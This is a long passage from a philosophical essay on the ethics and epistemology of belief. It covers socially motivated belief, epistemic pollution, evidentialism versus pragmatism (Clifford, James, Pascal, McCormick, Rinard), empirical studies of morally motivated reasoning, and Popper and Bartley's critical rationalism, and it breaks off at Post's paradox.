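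This conflicts with Porot and Mandelbaum's view that people accept claims first and reject them only with effort. In an experiment often cited for that view, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues gave people statements supposedly defining Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then told them which were false. People who were distracted at that moment tended to remember the false statements as true. But Sperber and colleagues point out that what a Monishna was didn't matter to anyone. When other researchers used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as whether Patrick is a good father, the automatic acceptance disappeared.

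People are much worse at spotting a liar from his manner. Sperber and colleagues report that this is hard even for trained people, and even when the liar is three years old. This counts against Joshi's claim that people can usually tell whether someone believes what they say.

Groups can also stop checking their beliefs. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes a community of believers that didn't welcome dissenters and made it hard for even a neutral observer to attend its officially public meetings. A newcomer there would hear a lot of agreement, but this would be very weak evidence that the beliefs were true.

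### A polluted environment

Philosophers have suggested that laypeople can judge which experts to trust by their qualifications, their record of predictions, how well they answer objections, their honesty and whether their peers agree with them. Levy thinks these signs are now too easy to fake, a problem he calls epistemic pollution. For example, opponents of climate science set up a "Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change", whose reports copied the format of the United Nations panel's. Drug companies worked with the publisher Elsevier on promotional material that looked like academic journals.

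Even honest research can mislead people if someone chooses which studies they see. Good experiments sometimes produce wrong results by chance, and small ones do so more often. A company can therefore pay for many small, well-run studies and publicise only those that suit it. In a model by O'Connor and Weatherall, this makes policymakers increasingly confident of something false while the scientists converge on the truth. Such campaigns can fool experts too. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science who later helped expose them, once taught students a discredited argument about acid rain as one side of a live debate.

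Levy's examples of pollution are convincing, but they also count against his claim that people with bad beliefs are reasoning well. He excuses the lost tourist because he assumes she has no reason to suspect tampering. Yet he also says that ordinary people know well that others fake the signs of expertise. A tourist who knows there are pranksters around should be unsure of every map, including the one her friends are using. Pollution can therefore justify doubts about climate science much more easily than confidence that climate change is a hoax.

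### When a feeling carries information

A feeling can be good evidence if the person has learned it from experience. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* describes nurses in newborn intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found a set of signs. Some were new to medicine, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

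Suppose such a nurse feels uneasy about 80% of the babies who are developing an infection and 10% of the others. Her unease then has a likelihood ratio of 8. If 2% of the babies on her ward are developing an infection, her unease about a particular baby raises the probability that the baby is one of them from 2% to about 14%. The baby is probably fine, but a blood test is clearly worthwhile.

Kahneman and Klein disagreed much less than they expected, though Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuition goes wrong and Klein had long studied experts whose intuition works. Both accept the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is simply recognition, in which a situation brings back patterns from memory. Intuition can therefore be skilled only if the situation contains signs that help predict the outcome and the person has had enough chances to learn them. Newborns and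 burning buildings meet the first condition. The stock market probably doesn't, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

Practice also has to come with accurate feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches kept coming true. Recruiters have a milder version of this problem, since they see how the people they hired turn out but not how the people they rejected would have done.

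The strength of a feeling is a poor guide to its accuracy. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell how well each would do, even after figures from the training school showed his assessments were almost worthless. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than how good it is, so flimsy evidence that repeats itself makes people too confident. When four friends repeat one friend's idea, it can feel like four pieces of evidence, and a story can feel proven because its parts fit together.

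Skill at one kind of judgment doesn't guarantee skill at another. An auditor may be excellent at judging whether a firm's customers will pay what they owe, but bad at sensing fraud. So if a neurologist felt uneasy about Nora's headaches, the strength of that feeling as evidence would depend on whether the neurologist had seen many similar patients and learned what was wrong with them. Nora's own relief at having found a harmless cause is very weak evidence, since she has had only one set of headaches to learn from.

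### Joshi's debunking argument

Where Levy sees evidence in what a group believes, Joshi sees a reason for doubt. A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by showing where it came from. Joshi's concerns beliefs like Susan's that climate change is bunk. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Some beliefs meet Joshi's three conditions for socially adaptive belief: mistakes cost the believer almost nothing, other people reward or punish the belief, and the evidence is hard to check.
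2. Under these conditions, people tend to end up with the belief that their group rewards, because the reward affects how they gather and weigh evidence.
3. The reward depends on what the group wants people to believe, so it would push them just as hard if the belief were false.
4. A belief that people hold because of such a push is not fully justified.
5. People can't detect the push by examining their own thoughts, because the belief seems to them to follow from the evidence. Someone whose belief meets the three conditions should therefore be less confident of it.

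Joshi compares this to flying at high altitude. A pilot who is short of oxygen may feel fine and still make bad decisions, so above a certain height following a procedure is safer than trusting one's own judgement. A believer can use the three conditions to recognise when she is in a similar position.

We can't tell from the argument how far confidence should fall. Joshi recommends becoming more agnostic, but that isn't always right. In the earlier model, approval moved Omar's credence that the tram would ruin the shops from 0.30 to 0.50. At 0.50 he is already fully agnostic, but he should still return to 0.30.

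Levy would reject the third step, since a group that is usually right will tend to reward true beliefs. Joshi, in *Socially Motivated Belief and Its Epistemic Discontents*, considers this reply by imagining someone who believes whatever a highly reliable oracle tells her. She may be hopelessly biased in the oracle's favour, but her beliefs will mostly be true. A partisan could say that her party is just as reliable.

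Joshi's first answer is that American parties bundle issues that have little to do with each other, such as abortion, the minimum wage and climate change, and it would be odd if one party were right about all of them and the other wrong about all. This seems persuasive for abortion and the minimum wage, but less so for vaccines, evolution and climate change, because a party whose members generally trusted scientists could be right about all three for the same reason.

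The other answers concern how evidence reaches the believer. Suppose someone draws ten marbles from the top of an urn and gets eight blue and two red. She would normally conclude that most of the marbles are blue. Then she learns that somebody weighted the red ones with iron and shook the urn. If a red marble was only a quarter as likely as a blue one to end up near the top, she should expect eight blue and two red from an urn that is half red. Similarly, a group that punishes people for mentioning awkward facts makes those facts less likely to reach the believer. A believer who chose her oracle because she liked the temple has no reason to think she picked a reliable one.

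### Does the argument prove too much?

The argument could also undermine beliefs that nobody should give up, though most are safe because they fail at least one of the conditions. Anyone can check that 2 + 2 = 4, and a mistake about whether to take antibiotics could do serious harm. The belief that humans built the pyramids is a harder case, because being wrong about it would do most people no harm, they can't easily check it, and anyone who credits aliens will meet some disapproval.

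Joshi replies that someone who believed in alien builders would probably reason badly about other things too, which would be harmful. Joshi adds that people react to such a claim with amusement rather than anger, because no group's identity depends on the pyramids, and that archaeologists don't face social pressure to reach a particular answer about who built them. This last reply is the best one, but it changes the argument, which now depends on whether the people who supply the believer's evidence are under social pressure, as well as whether she is.

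The argument also seems to apply equally to both sides of a dispute. A woman whose friends would be appalled if she doubted climate change meets the same three conditions as Susan. If both became less confident, they might seem bound to meet in the middle, which would be absurd when the evidence strongly favours one side.

But correcting for equal pressures means going back to the evidence, not splitting the difference. Suppose Omar's cousin Leila has the same evidence about the tram, which supports a credence of 0.30 that it will ruin the shops, but her friends reward her for doubting this. With the same stakes as Omar, she ends up at 0.10 while he ends up at 0.50. When each corrects for the pressure, both arrive at 0.30. Similarly, the woman who accepts climate change can discount her friends' approval and still rely on the scientific consensus. Levy argues that such a consensus is reliable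 when all the relevant disciplines have tested it over a long period, as they have for climate change but had not for Covid-19 early in the pandemic.

Joshi also separates the argument from mere disagreement. Doctors once believed in bloodletting, but that is no reason to doubt modern medicine, because those doctors had much less evidence than doctors have now. The argument doesn't favour contrarians either. Someone who rejects whatever his group believes may escape the objection, unless he has found friends who admire contrarians, but he can still have terrible reasons for his views.

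A third objection is that people often reward each other for being right. Sperber and colleagues note that someone who misleads the people she deals with every day may gain in the short run but lose her reputation. In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, a later reply to a critic, Sperber (2013) argues that much of the honesty in human communication exists because listeners are on their guard. In Omar's model, friends who mocked people for getting things wrong would increase the penalty for error and so shrink the distortion.

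This is a good reason not to treat all social pressure as a threat to the truth. But friends can punish a mistake only if they find out about it, and under the third condition the evidence is hard to check. Reputation should therefore be a better check on a neighbour's advice about plumbers than on their explanation of inequality. It can work for political commentators when they make predictions that anyone can check. In 2003, after five weeks of searching had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who had supported the war, told readers to come back in five months. If the searchers still had nothing by then, he wrote, "we will have a credibility problem". They found none, but few commentators set such a clear test.

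## Can there be good reasons to believe other than evidence?

Nora's relief at having found a harmless cause for her headaches is almost no evidence about whether bread causes them. But the relief is worth having, and philosophers disagree about whether that gives her a reason to keep the belief. Evidentialists hold that only evidence can be a reason for or against believing something, while pragmatists hold that the benefits of a belief can be reasons too.

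### Clifford's ship and James's reply

The modern debate began with a story in the mathematician W. K. Clifford's "The Ethics of Belief" (1877). A shipowner is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows that it is old and has often needed repairs, and he wonders whether to pay for an overhaul. He talks himself out of his doubts by reasoning that the ship has come home safely from many voyages and that Providence will surely protect all those families. He watches it leave without worry, and collects the insurance money when it sinks.

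Clifford thinks the owner is guilty of the deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. Clifford thinks he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. He concludes that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

The story doesn't support a rule that broad. Strangers' lives depended on the shipowner's belief, whereas Nora mostly harms herself if she is wrong about bread. Clifford answered that no belief is really private, because every careless belief makes us more credulous and encourages carelessness in others. But that is a claim about consequences, and it seems unlikely that the consequences are bad every time.

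The philosopher and psychologist William James replied in "The Will to Believe" (1896). He argued that our hopes and fears may settle a question if the evidence can't settle it and the choice is:

- live, meaning that both answers seem like real possibilities to the person choosing
- forced, meaning that there is no way to avoid choosing
- momentous, meaning that a lot depends on it and the chance may not come again.

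James's conditions don't excuse the shipowner, who could have had the ship inspected. They don't help Nora either, because she could find out more by having someone hide bread in her food some weeks and not others. James was mainly thinking of religious belief.

James argues that we want to believe truths and also to avoid errors, and that these aims conflict. Someone who believes nothing makes no mistakes but misses every truth. In signal detection terms, Clifford wants everyone to use a strict criterion, but evidence about a claim doesn't determine where the criterion should be. James thinks that a person who refuses to believe in God until there is proof is acting on a fear of error, which is as much a feeling as hope is.

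An evidentialist can agree that values affect the criterion and still deny that life forces anyone to believe, since it usually only forces us to act. A walker lost in fog has to pick a path, but she can take the left one while thinking it has only a 40% chance of being right. Philosophers call it "acceptance" when someone relies on a claim for some purpose without necessarily believing it, as a lawyer may do with a client's innocence. James would have resisted this distinction, because he thought we measure belief by action.

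### Pascal's wager

Two centuries earlier, the mathematician Blaise Pascal had argued for belief in God from its benefits alone. Suppose the probability that God exists is p, that believers receive a reward R if he does, and that they give up pleasures worth c for nothing if he doesn't. If we count unbelief as worth 0, believing has an expected value of

p × R − (1 − p) × c

With p at 0.01, R at 1,000 and c at 5, this comes to 10 − 4.95, or about 5. So believing is the better bet even though the belief is 99% likely to be false. Pascal took the reward to be infinite, so any probability above zero is enough.

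The reward promised in Pascal's wager does not make God's existence more probable, because it would be just as attractive if there were no God. The wager therefore goes further than William James, who allowed people to believe out of hope only when the evidence could not settle the question.

The best-known objection to Pascal's wager is that there might be other gods, including one who gives an infinite reward only to honest doubters. Doubting then has an infinite expected value too, and the calculation no longer favours belief. This is a serious problem for the calculation, but it doesn't show that benefits can never be reasons to believe. Pascal knew that people can't believe at will, so he advised them to go to mass and take holy water until belief came. The wager might well give someone a reason to go to mass, but evidentialists deny that it also gives her a reason to believe.

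### The case for evidence alone

Nishi Shah's argument for evidentialism starts from what happens when we ask ourselves what to believe. If Nora asks whether to believe that bread causes her headaches, she immediately finds herself asking whether it does. Shah calls this feature of deliberation transparency. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Something is a reason for a person to believe a claim only if she could use it in deciding whether to believe the claim.
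2. When she asks whether to believe the claim, only the question of whether it is true can settle the matter.
3. Only evidence bears on whether it is true.
4. So only evidence can be a reason to believe it.

The philosopher Miriam McCormick denies step 2. In *Belief, Control, and Evidence*, a Syndicate symposium on her book *Believing Against the Evidence*, she accepts that the two questions usually coincide, and says this is because anyone with goals has a strong interest in true beliefs. Sullivan-Bissett objects that other interests can outweigh this one. A large enough bribe should then get someone to believe an obvious falsehood, but, as in Joshi's flat-earth case, it wouldn't. McCormick replies that she means an interest in having a mind that generally produces true beliefs. Such a system, like blood circulation, is hard to override, but a good one would allow exceptions where truth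 doesn't matter.

Sullivan-Bissett also doubts McCormick's examples of people who believe for practical reasons. She thinks the benefits in these cases only change how much evidence a person requires, and that the person still bases the belief on evidence. McCormick answers that we can describe the cases this way but don't have to. Neither has an example that would force the other to concede.

In any case, transparency concerns what people are able to do. Sullivan-Bissett defends it while agreeing with McCormick that believing without enough evidence can be permissible. To get from transparency to evidentialism, Shah needs step 1, which is also open to doubt. Mark Schroeder imagines a man who loves surprise parties, but only if they surprise him. A party waiting in the next room is a reason for him to go in, but he can't use that reason in deciding without spoiling the surprise.

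Another argument is that benefits are the wrong kind of reason for belief. Suppose a demon threatens to torture you unless you admire him. You have a good reason to want to admire him, and to take a pill that would make you do so, but the threat doesn't make him admirable. Evidentialists say that benefits similarly give us reasons to want a belief or to bring it about, but that a reason to believe something has to show that it is worth believing, meaning likely to be true. Pragmatists reject this requirement because they think it assumes what evidentialists are trying to prove, since a belief could also be worth having because it does some good.

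Selim Berker used ties between reasons to argue in 2018 that if evidence and benefits were both reasons for belief, we would need a way to combine them, and that no sensible way exists. When the evidence for and against a claim balances exactly, a person should suspend judgement, whereas someone choosing between two equally good trains may take either. If the evidence favours a friend's guilt and the value of the friendship favours believing in his innocence equally strongly, it is hard to say whether we would have to suspend judgement or could believe whichever we liked.

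A pragmatist can deny that evidence needs its own rule for ties. Suppose a true belief is worth 1, a false one costs 2, and suspending judgement is worth 0. At a credence of 0.5, believing and disbelieving are each worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so suspending is best. Ordinary weighing of costs and benefits has given the right answer for balanced evidence. If believing also brings a benefit b, then at credence p it is worth

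p − 2(1 − p) + b

which is more than 0 when p is above (2 − b)/3. Without the benefit, she needs a credence above 0.67 to believe the claim. With a benefit of 0.5, she needs only 0.5.

So evidence and benefits can be combined, but under the formula we should also believe a claim with no chance of being true if the benefit is above 2. An evidentialist would add that the formula only identifies which belief would be best to have. This is the wrong-kind objection again, and I don't think Berker's argument can persuade anyone who has already rejected that objection.

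### Treating belief like action

Susanna Rinard defends an especially strong form of pragmatism. In "No Exception for Belief" (2017), she argues that we should judge the rationality of beliefs by the same standard as everything else. If wearing a raincoat is rational when it has the best expected results, the same is true of holding a belief. Evidence still matters a great deal on this view, because false beliefs usually lead to bad decisions.

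This view is attractive partly because it gives a single answer. Some philosophers would tell Nora that she should give up her belief when judged by the evidence, but keep it when judged by her happiness. She may reasonably ask what she should do overall.

In reply to the argument from transparency, Rinard grants that perhaps nobody can believe something without evidence, but says that evidence can help produce a belief without being the reason for it. A woman might reread her old references before a job interview because she needs to feel confident. Rinard could say that the woman believes in herself for the sake of the interview, and that the references enable her to do so. An evidentialist would say that the interview is her reason only for rereading the references, which are her reason for believing in herself. McCormick notes in the Syndicate symposium that Rinard thinks definitions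 of "believing for a reason" strict enough to exclude benefits would also exclude ordinary practical reasons for action.

Rinard's view implies that it could be rational to believe that the earth is flat for a billion dollars, if a pill made that possible. McCormick avoids this implication by allowing practical reasons only when the evidence is neutral or absent. Her main examples are beliefs that give life meaning, such as the belief that humans have a greater capacity for love and kindness than for evil. She thinks we should excuse plane crash survivors who are sure of rescue despite overwhelming evidence that it won't come, but that their belief isn't fully permissible.

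McCormick also tries to explain how we can blame people for beliefs they didn't choose. Nora can't just decide to stop believing that bread gives her headaches, but she can ask whether her memory of the past few months is reliable and whether she has read only one side. McCormick argues that we are responsible for these habits of forming and checking beliefs, much as we are responsible for our characters, and that belief therefore doesn't need its own ethics. Evidentialists can accept this account of responsibility, but they have to deny McCormick's further claim that truth matters in belief only because true beliefs are useful.

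Dustin Nelson, another contributor to the symposium, thinks that McCormick and her opponents are partly addressing different questions. It may be morally fine to hold a belief because it makes life better, just as it is fine to love one's daughter, but that doesn't make it a good belief by the standards we use to judge evidence and knowledge. This seems right about many of the examples, though it doesn't answer Nora's question about what to do overall.

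### Confidence, friendship and faith

James's most persuasive examples are beliefs that help make themselves true. Suppose a climber has to jump across a gap, and climbers like her succeed 90% of the time if they are confident and 20% of the time if they hesitate. Her credence that she will succeed fits the evidence if it is 0.9 when she is confident or 0.2 when she is hesitant. Because the evidence supports either attitude once she has it, she can prefer the useful one without believing anything against the evidence. An evidentialist can say that she is choosing a frame of mind rather than a belief, and that her credence then follows from what she knows about confident climbers.

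This doesn't justify optimism in general. If confident climbers succeeded only 60% of the time, a credence of 0.9 would be far too high, however much it helped.

A belief about the past can't make itself true, but Sarah Stroud argued in 2006 that friendship can require us to think better of a friend than a neutral observer would on the same evidence. In *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2020) tested people's views with a story about a student called Adam, who learns that the campus police have found cocaine in his old friend John's room. John says it isn't his and asks Adam to believe him. Then Adam hears that John has no roommate, has been seen with drug dealers and keeps missing classes.

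Evidentialists have two good replies. Adam has known John since elementary school, and what he knows of John's character is evidence. Loyalty may also be a matter of what Adam does, such as questioning the rumours and standing by John during the investigation. But John asked to be believed, and he might be hurt to learn that his loyal friend privately thinks he is probably guilty. Yet if Adam would believe him whatever the evidence was, John would learn nothing from being believed about how honest he seems. McCormick takes a position in between, that Adam may believe the best of John out of love if the evidence is closely balanced, but not by ignoring evidence.

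*Faith and Epistemology* (2018) describes faith as relying on a way of forming beliefs even though it seems to you to have some shortcoming. The faith is justified if the apparent shortcoming isn't a real problem. On this account, people can need faith even when they have good evidence, although faith looks like the clearest case of believing beyond the evidence. For example, someone who is afraid of heights needs faith to walk onto the glass bridge over the Grand Canyon, despite having excellent evidence that it will hold. An officer loading escape pods in an emergency may need faith in his own arithmetic to send 13 groups of six to a pod that holds 80 people, because he has no time to check his correct total of 78.

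Such faith gives pragmatists no support, because the evidence was good all along and people only had to overcome the feeling of doubt. Reasoning itself is a harder case. We can't justify learning from past experience without pointing out that it has worked in the past, which is circular, and any defence of logic has to use logic. *Faith and Epistemology* holds that we should trust these methods anyway. McCormick similarly permits some basic beliefs that evidence can't establish, such as belief in an external world, but her reason is the part they play in a good life.

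People with bad methods can describe themselves in the same way, which is a problem for this account. According to legend, Cardinal Bellarmine refused to look through Galileo's telescope because he considered the Bible and his religious tradition a better guide to the heavens. Each man's method had the better record by its own standards. *Faith and Epistemology* maintains that they weren't equally rational, but being rational didn't give Galileo an argument that Bellarmine would have accepted. Fideists, who hold that faith isn't subject to rational criticism, would go further and say that Bellarmine didn't need an argument.

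### What ordinary people think

Psychologists such as Kunda have usually assumed that people disapprove of motivated reasoning and so have to hide their own from themselves. To test this, Cusimano and Lombrozo gave each of 839 Americans one of six stories, including the one about Adam and John. Participants said what a perfectly detached AI would estimate from everything the main character knew, and then what the character ought to believe.

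| Belief | Detached estimate | What the character ought to believe | Participants who went beyond the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newlywed's marriage will last | 49% | 68% | 33% |
| A woman's husband will survive a rare cancer | 24% | 36% | 23% |
| A Black stranger in an area with many gang members is harmless | 30% | 39% | 14% |
| A badly behaved pupil will behave tomorrow | 17% | 25% | 13% |
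| John is innocent | 39% | 44% | 9% |
| A woman at a clinic is a surgeon, though most surgeons there are men | 30% | 31% | 8% |

On average, people thought the character should be 10 percentage points more optimistic than the detached estimate. The last column is relevant to the dispute between McCormick and Sullivan-Bissett. Participants had also said which range of estimates would be consistent with the evidence, and 17% recommended a belief more optimistic than that range allowed. Looser standards of evidence can't explain those answers. But most participants stayed within the range, and they also allowed the character a slightly more optimistic range than the AI (up to 54% instead of 50%), as Sullivan-Bissett would expect.

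In the marriage and cancer stories, optimism might help bring about the good outcome. It can't in John's story, where the effect was only 5 points. People may also have thought that Adam should act as if John were innocent, and had no other way to say so.

In a second study, 1,021 people judged two characters who had the same information. One had a moral reason for optimism, such as loyalty, and the other just preferred to be optimistic. People thought optimism was more justified for the character with the moral reason (5.02 against 4.34 on a 7-point scale), but they thought that character was just as justified in following the evidence (5.04). So a moral reason seems to make the optimistic belief acceptable, but not better than the belief the evidence supports.

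PsyPost's *People think that others ought to believe what would be morally beneficial* quotes Cusimano warning that people might approve of believing something for its moral benefits in others but not in themselves. *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2023) reports later studies suggesting that they approve of it in themselves too. Participants considered claims such as "God exists" and "people have free will", and said what their evidence supported, whether they believed the claim, and whether believing it would make them better or more helpful people. When their evidence didn't favour a claim, they believed it only 17% of the time, compared with 43% for the fifth of beliefs with the most moral value, which they generally felt justified in holding. The studies found no such pattern for beliefs that would merely make life easier.

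These figures include cases in which people thought the evidence was evenly balanced, so some participants may have been doing only what James and McCormick permit. People may also see moral value in a belief because they already hold it. Someone who believes in God, for example, is more likely to think that believing makes people better. The later experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read one of two similar studies of restaurant tipping. Those whose study found that ethnic minorities tip less than white people judged it more harshly than the other group judged theirs. They recognised that moral concerns had influenced their judgement and approved of that influence.

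*Believe What You Will*, a University of British Columbia dissertation (Jettinghoff, 2025), looked at differences between people. In its first four studies, Americans decided whether information counted as evidence about gun bans or taxes on the wealthy. In one of these studies, 336 people judged an economic study, a citizen's experience, an opinion poll and a pastor's opinion. They counted information as evidence 49% of the time when it suited their views and 18% when it didn't.

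One person's experience can be weak evidence, so counting it isn't necessarily a mistake. But people's standards depended on which side the story supported, and that needs explaining. Their earlier beliefs could be part of the reason. In the two studies about taxes, some participants first sorted types of source into evidence and non-evidence without knowing which side each would support. Afterwards they no longer counted weak information as evidence when it suited them, but they still dismissed economic studies that didn't. The overall reduction in bias was clear in one study and fell just short of statistical significance in the other.

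The next four studies asked people what should influence factual beliefs. Jettinghoff found three groups. "Empiricists" mostly approved of accuracy alone, "moralists" approved of accuracy and morality, and "indiscriminates" also approved of emotions and were less opposed to social influences. In the sample that best matched the American population, these groups made up 20%, 49% and 31%. The proportions varied a lot between samples, but empiricists were never much more than a third.

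Two of these studies also tested whether people follow their own standards. Participants took a test of analytic or emotional intelligence and received false results, 20 percentiles above or below what they had expected. Only the indiscriminates then changed their rating of the skill's usefulness to suit their result, by 0.26 points on a five-point scale in one study and 0.16 in the other. Participants described their standards only after getting their results, so the results may have affected what they said. If they did not, self-deception would be less common than Kunda thought, because the people who changed their beliefs to suit their results saw nothing wrong with doing so.

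In two final studies, people judged anecdotes and opinions about why Black Americans are more likely than white Americans to be in prison. This time the empiricists favoured congenial information as much as the moralists did, and the indiscriminates were the least biased. In the second of these studies, even the empiricists approved of moral influences on belief almost as much as of accuracy. Participants who said it was right to let their moral values affect their judgements in the study were more biased, so at least some of them seem to have been knowingly biased.

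## Can someone who rejects reason escape rational assessment?

Evidentialists and pragmatists disagree about what counts as a reason for belief, but both offer reasons for their view. Some people reject the demand for reasons itself. Suppose a neurologist looks at Nora's headache record and tells her that she should be much less sure about bread, and Nora answers that she doesn't go by evidence. Her answer is a kind of anti-rationalism, which denies that beliefs should answer to reasons and evidence, or at least that they always should. She could mean several quite different things:

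- Intuition, rules of thumb or tradition lead to the truth more reliably than explicit reasoning does. Her body, she says, knows more about bread than a table of dates.
- Her belief is a matter of faith and so beyond rational criticism, as fideists hold.
- The neurologist has one way of judging beliefs, she has another, and neither is better. This is relativism about standards.
- Usefulness matters more than truth. The belief makes her happier, so she doesn't care whether bread ever gave her a headache.

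### Claims about which method works

People often wrongly assume that someone who prefers intuition or tradition rejects reason. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in a book that people should be more rational. Another psychologist, Howard Gardner, objected that respect and relationships matter too, and compared reason unfavourably with religion and tradition. Pinker replied, in effect, that Gardner had to use reason to make this case. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that he thought the reply missed the point, since Gardner can hardly have meant that reason is always useless.

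Perhaps Pinker and Gardner disagree because Pinker wants people to weigh the pros and cons of everything they do, while Gardner wants them to rely on rules of thumb. On Alexander's reading, Gardner objects that Communists reasoned their way to a theory that permitted oppression, when the simple rule that every human being deserves respect would have stopped them.

A rule can beat case-by-case judgement even when the judgement is usually good. Suppose a man considers each offer of drugs on its merits. He judges correctly 99 times out of 100 and gains an evening's fun worth 1 each time, but the one time he is wrong he loses 200. His average result is (99 − 200)/100, or about −1, so he would do better to refuse every offer and get 0. If he lost only 50 by being wrong, judging each case would be better. Tradition can work the same way, by passing on rules that kept earlier generations out of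 trouble.

Nobody on either side calculates everything, though. Alexander deletes emails from Nigerian princes without estimating the expected value of a reply, and he doubts that Gardner, who is Jewish, follows all 613 commandments. Intuition is just as hard to do without. Most of us can tell a dog from a cat but can't give a rule for doing so that always works. The nurses who sensed infections in newborns also couldn't explain how at first.

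Alexander proposes trying both ways a few times and keeping whichever gives better results. He imagines a prospector who is good at finding diamonds but can't explain how. Suppose a mining company lets him and a geologist choose 100 sites each, and he finds diamonds at 30 of his while she finds them at 15 of hers. If they were equally good, a gap that large would occur in only about one in a hundred such trials. The company should hire the prospector, even though it doesn't know how he does it.

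Nora could test her trust in her body in much the same way. A friend could hide bread in her dinner on half the evenings in a month, and each morning Nora could write down whether she thought she had eaten any. If she did no better than chance, her body would be worse at detecting bread than she supposed. Someone who prefers intuition because it works therefore makes a claim that rational assessment could confirm.

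Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, defines rationality as systematized winning. He thinks that if the supposed rules of reason reliably leave people worse off, they are the wrong rules. Alexander likes that this definition lets a rational person use intuition, but notes that it also makes being against rationality impossible and being for it meaningless. He suggests that rationality is the study of how to find the truth. The prospector is good at finding diamonds but doesn't study them, so he can't teach his knack or use it to work out how to make diamonds in a laboratory.

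Trials can settle a dispute only if both sides agree about what counts as a good result. If Gardner thinks respect matters even when it makes nobody happier or better informed, he and Pinker disagree about values, and counting successes won't settle their dispute.

### The "you too" argument

Fideists have an argument that starts from a problem about giving reasons and doesn't depend on any method's record. *A Justification For Popper's Non-Justificationism* (Lam, 2007) traces the problem to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus. Whenever someone gives a reason for a belief, we can ask for a reason for that reason. The chain may go on for ever, stop at something she assumes, or circle back to what she was trying to support. None of these seems to justify the belief. Sextus concluded that we should suspend judgement about everything. Hardly anyone can live like that, so fideists recommend choosing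 something to believe and committing to it.

The demand for reasons also seems to fail its own test. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper considered the principle that we should discard any assumption that neither argument nor experience can support. Any argument for this principle would already assume that arguments count, so the principle has no independent support and, by its own standard, we should discard it. *Pancritical Rationalism Re Examined* (Cíntora, 2024) gives Clifford's rule against believing on insufficient evidence as an example of such a principle.

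William Bartley, a former student of Popper's, spelled out what an irrationalist could make of this. The argument's usual name is *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too":

1. For logical reasons, everyone has to make some commitment that they can't justify.
2. So the irrationalist may make any commitment he likes.
3. So nobody may criticise him for it.

Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1. Agassi (2012), in *Critical Rationalism, Comprehensive or Qualified*, points out that a starting assumption has to be rich enough to support further reasoning, and most candidates, such as the assumption that Superman exists, aren't. People can also give up a starting assumption later. Everyone sometimes leaves assumptions unexamined, but a fideist deliberately and permanently exempts one from examination.

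Agassi also wonders why people who call the choice arbitrary usually choose the faith of their parents. If they answer that it is convenient, convenience is their standard, and they should find out which faith is most convenient. The approval of family and neighbours would explain the pattern better than arbitrary choice.

Step 3 also conflicts with step 2. Suppose a rationalist commits herself to criticising every belief that goes against the evidence. She is entitled to this commitment under step 2, but under step 3 she may not act on it. An irrationalist who wants to keep both steps has to explain why he may act on his commitment and she may not act on hers.

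So the argument fails even if step 1 is true. But step 1 is still embarrassing for rationalists, because they seem to demand something of others that they can't provide themselves.

### Popper's faith and Bartley's alternative

Popper accepted step 1. He thought that arguments affect only people who are already willing to listen to them, so that willingness can't come from argument. He called it "an irrational faith in reason" and defended it on moral grounds, because he believed that irrationalism leads to violence. Lam recounts that shortly before Hitler came to power, a young member of the Nazi Party told Popper, "I don't argue: I shoot!" After discussions with Bartley, Popper toned down some of his language about faith in later editions but didn't remove it.

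Diller (2015), in *Pancritical rationalism*, considers the moral basis of Popper's choice one of its greatest assets, because it commits people to taking each other's arguments seriously. But Popper's moral case is also an argument. If irrationalism leads to violence, that is a reason to choose rationalism, and Lam concludes that the choice can count as rational after all. The case can also be challenged like any other argument, for instance by pointing out that many religious mystics have been pacifists.

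Bartley thought Popper had conceded too much. In *The Retreat to Commitment* (1962), he proposed pancritical rationalism. A pancritical rationalist holds all her beliefs open to criticism, including her rationalism, and keeps the ones that survive, without trying to justify them. She can test a theory against experience, compare it with its rivals, check it for contradictions, or ask whether it solves the problem it was meant to solve. It doesn't matter how she came by her position. According to Diller, Bartley saw nothing wrong with adopting pancritical rationalism by tossing yarrow stalks. If pancritical rationalism works, step 1 is false, because nobody has to protect any commitment from criticism.

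Miller (2007) defends a strict version of this approach in *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction*. Miller wants people to ask what is objectionable about being rational, to which the answer may be "nothing", instead of why they should be rational, which calls for a justification. On this view, a theory gains no justification by surviving criticism.

Miller's view that surviving a test is no reason to believe a theory is hard to accept. Suppose a test rejects 90% of false theories and 10% of true ones. A true theory is then nine times as likely to pass as a false one, so passing is good evidence that a theory is true. Miller could object that nobody has justified those percentages either. But his view leaves it unclear why anyone should rely on a well-tested drug rather than an untested one. Sepetyi argues in *Non-justificationism and the negativist legend about Karl Popper's philosophy*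 that weighing reasons is essential to rationality, and that Popper thought so too.

Other critics asked whether everything can be open to criticism. Watkins, in *Comprehensively Critical Rationalism*, credits Bartley with raising the important problem of whether anyone can hold rationalism in a way that meets its own requirements. But Watkins also gives an example that is awkward for Bartley, a nineteen-word English sentence stating that there is at least one English sentence of exactly nineteen words, which seems hard to fault. The usual reply is that we can still check the sentence by counting its words, and that Bartley requires only that criticism be possible, not that it succeed.

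### Post's paradox and Hauptli's dilemma

The philosopher John Post found a more serious problem, which also troubled Watkins and which Bartley himself set out clearly. It concerns two claims:

(A) All positions are open to criticism.

(B) Claim A is open to criticism.

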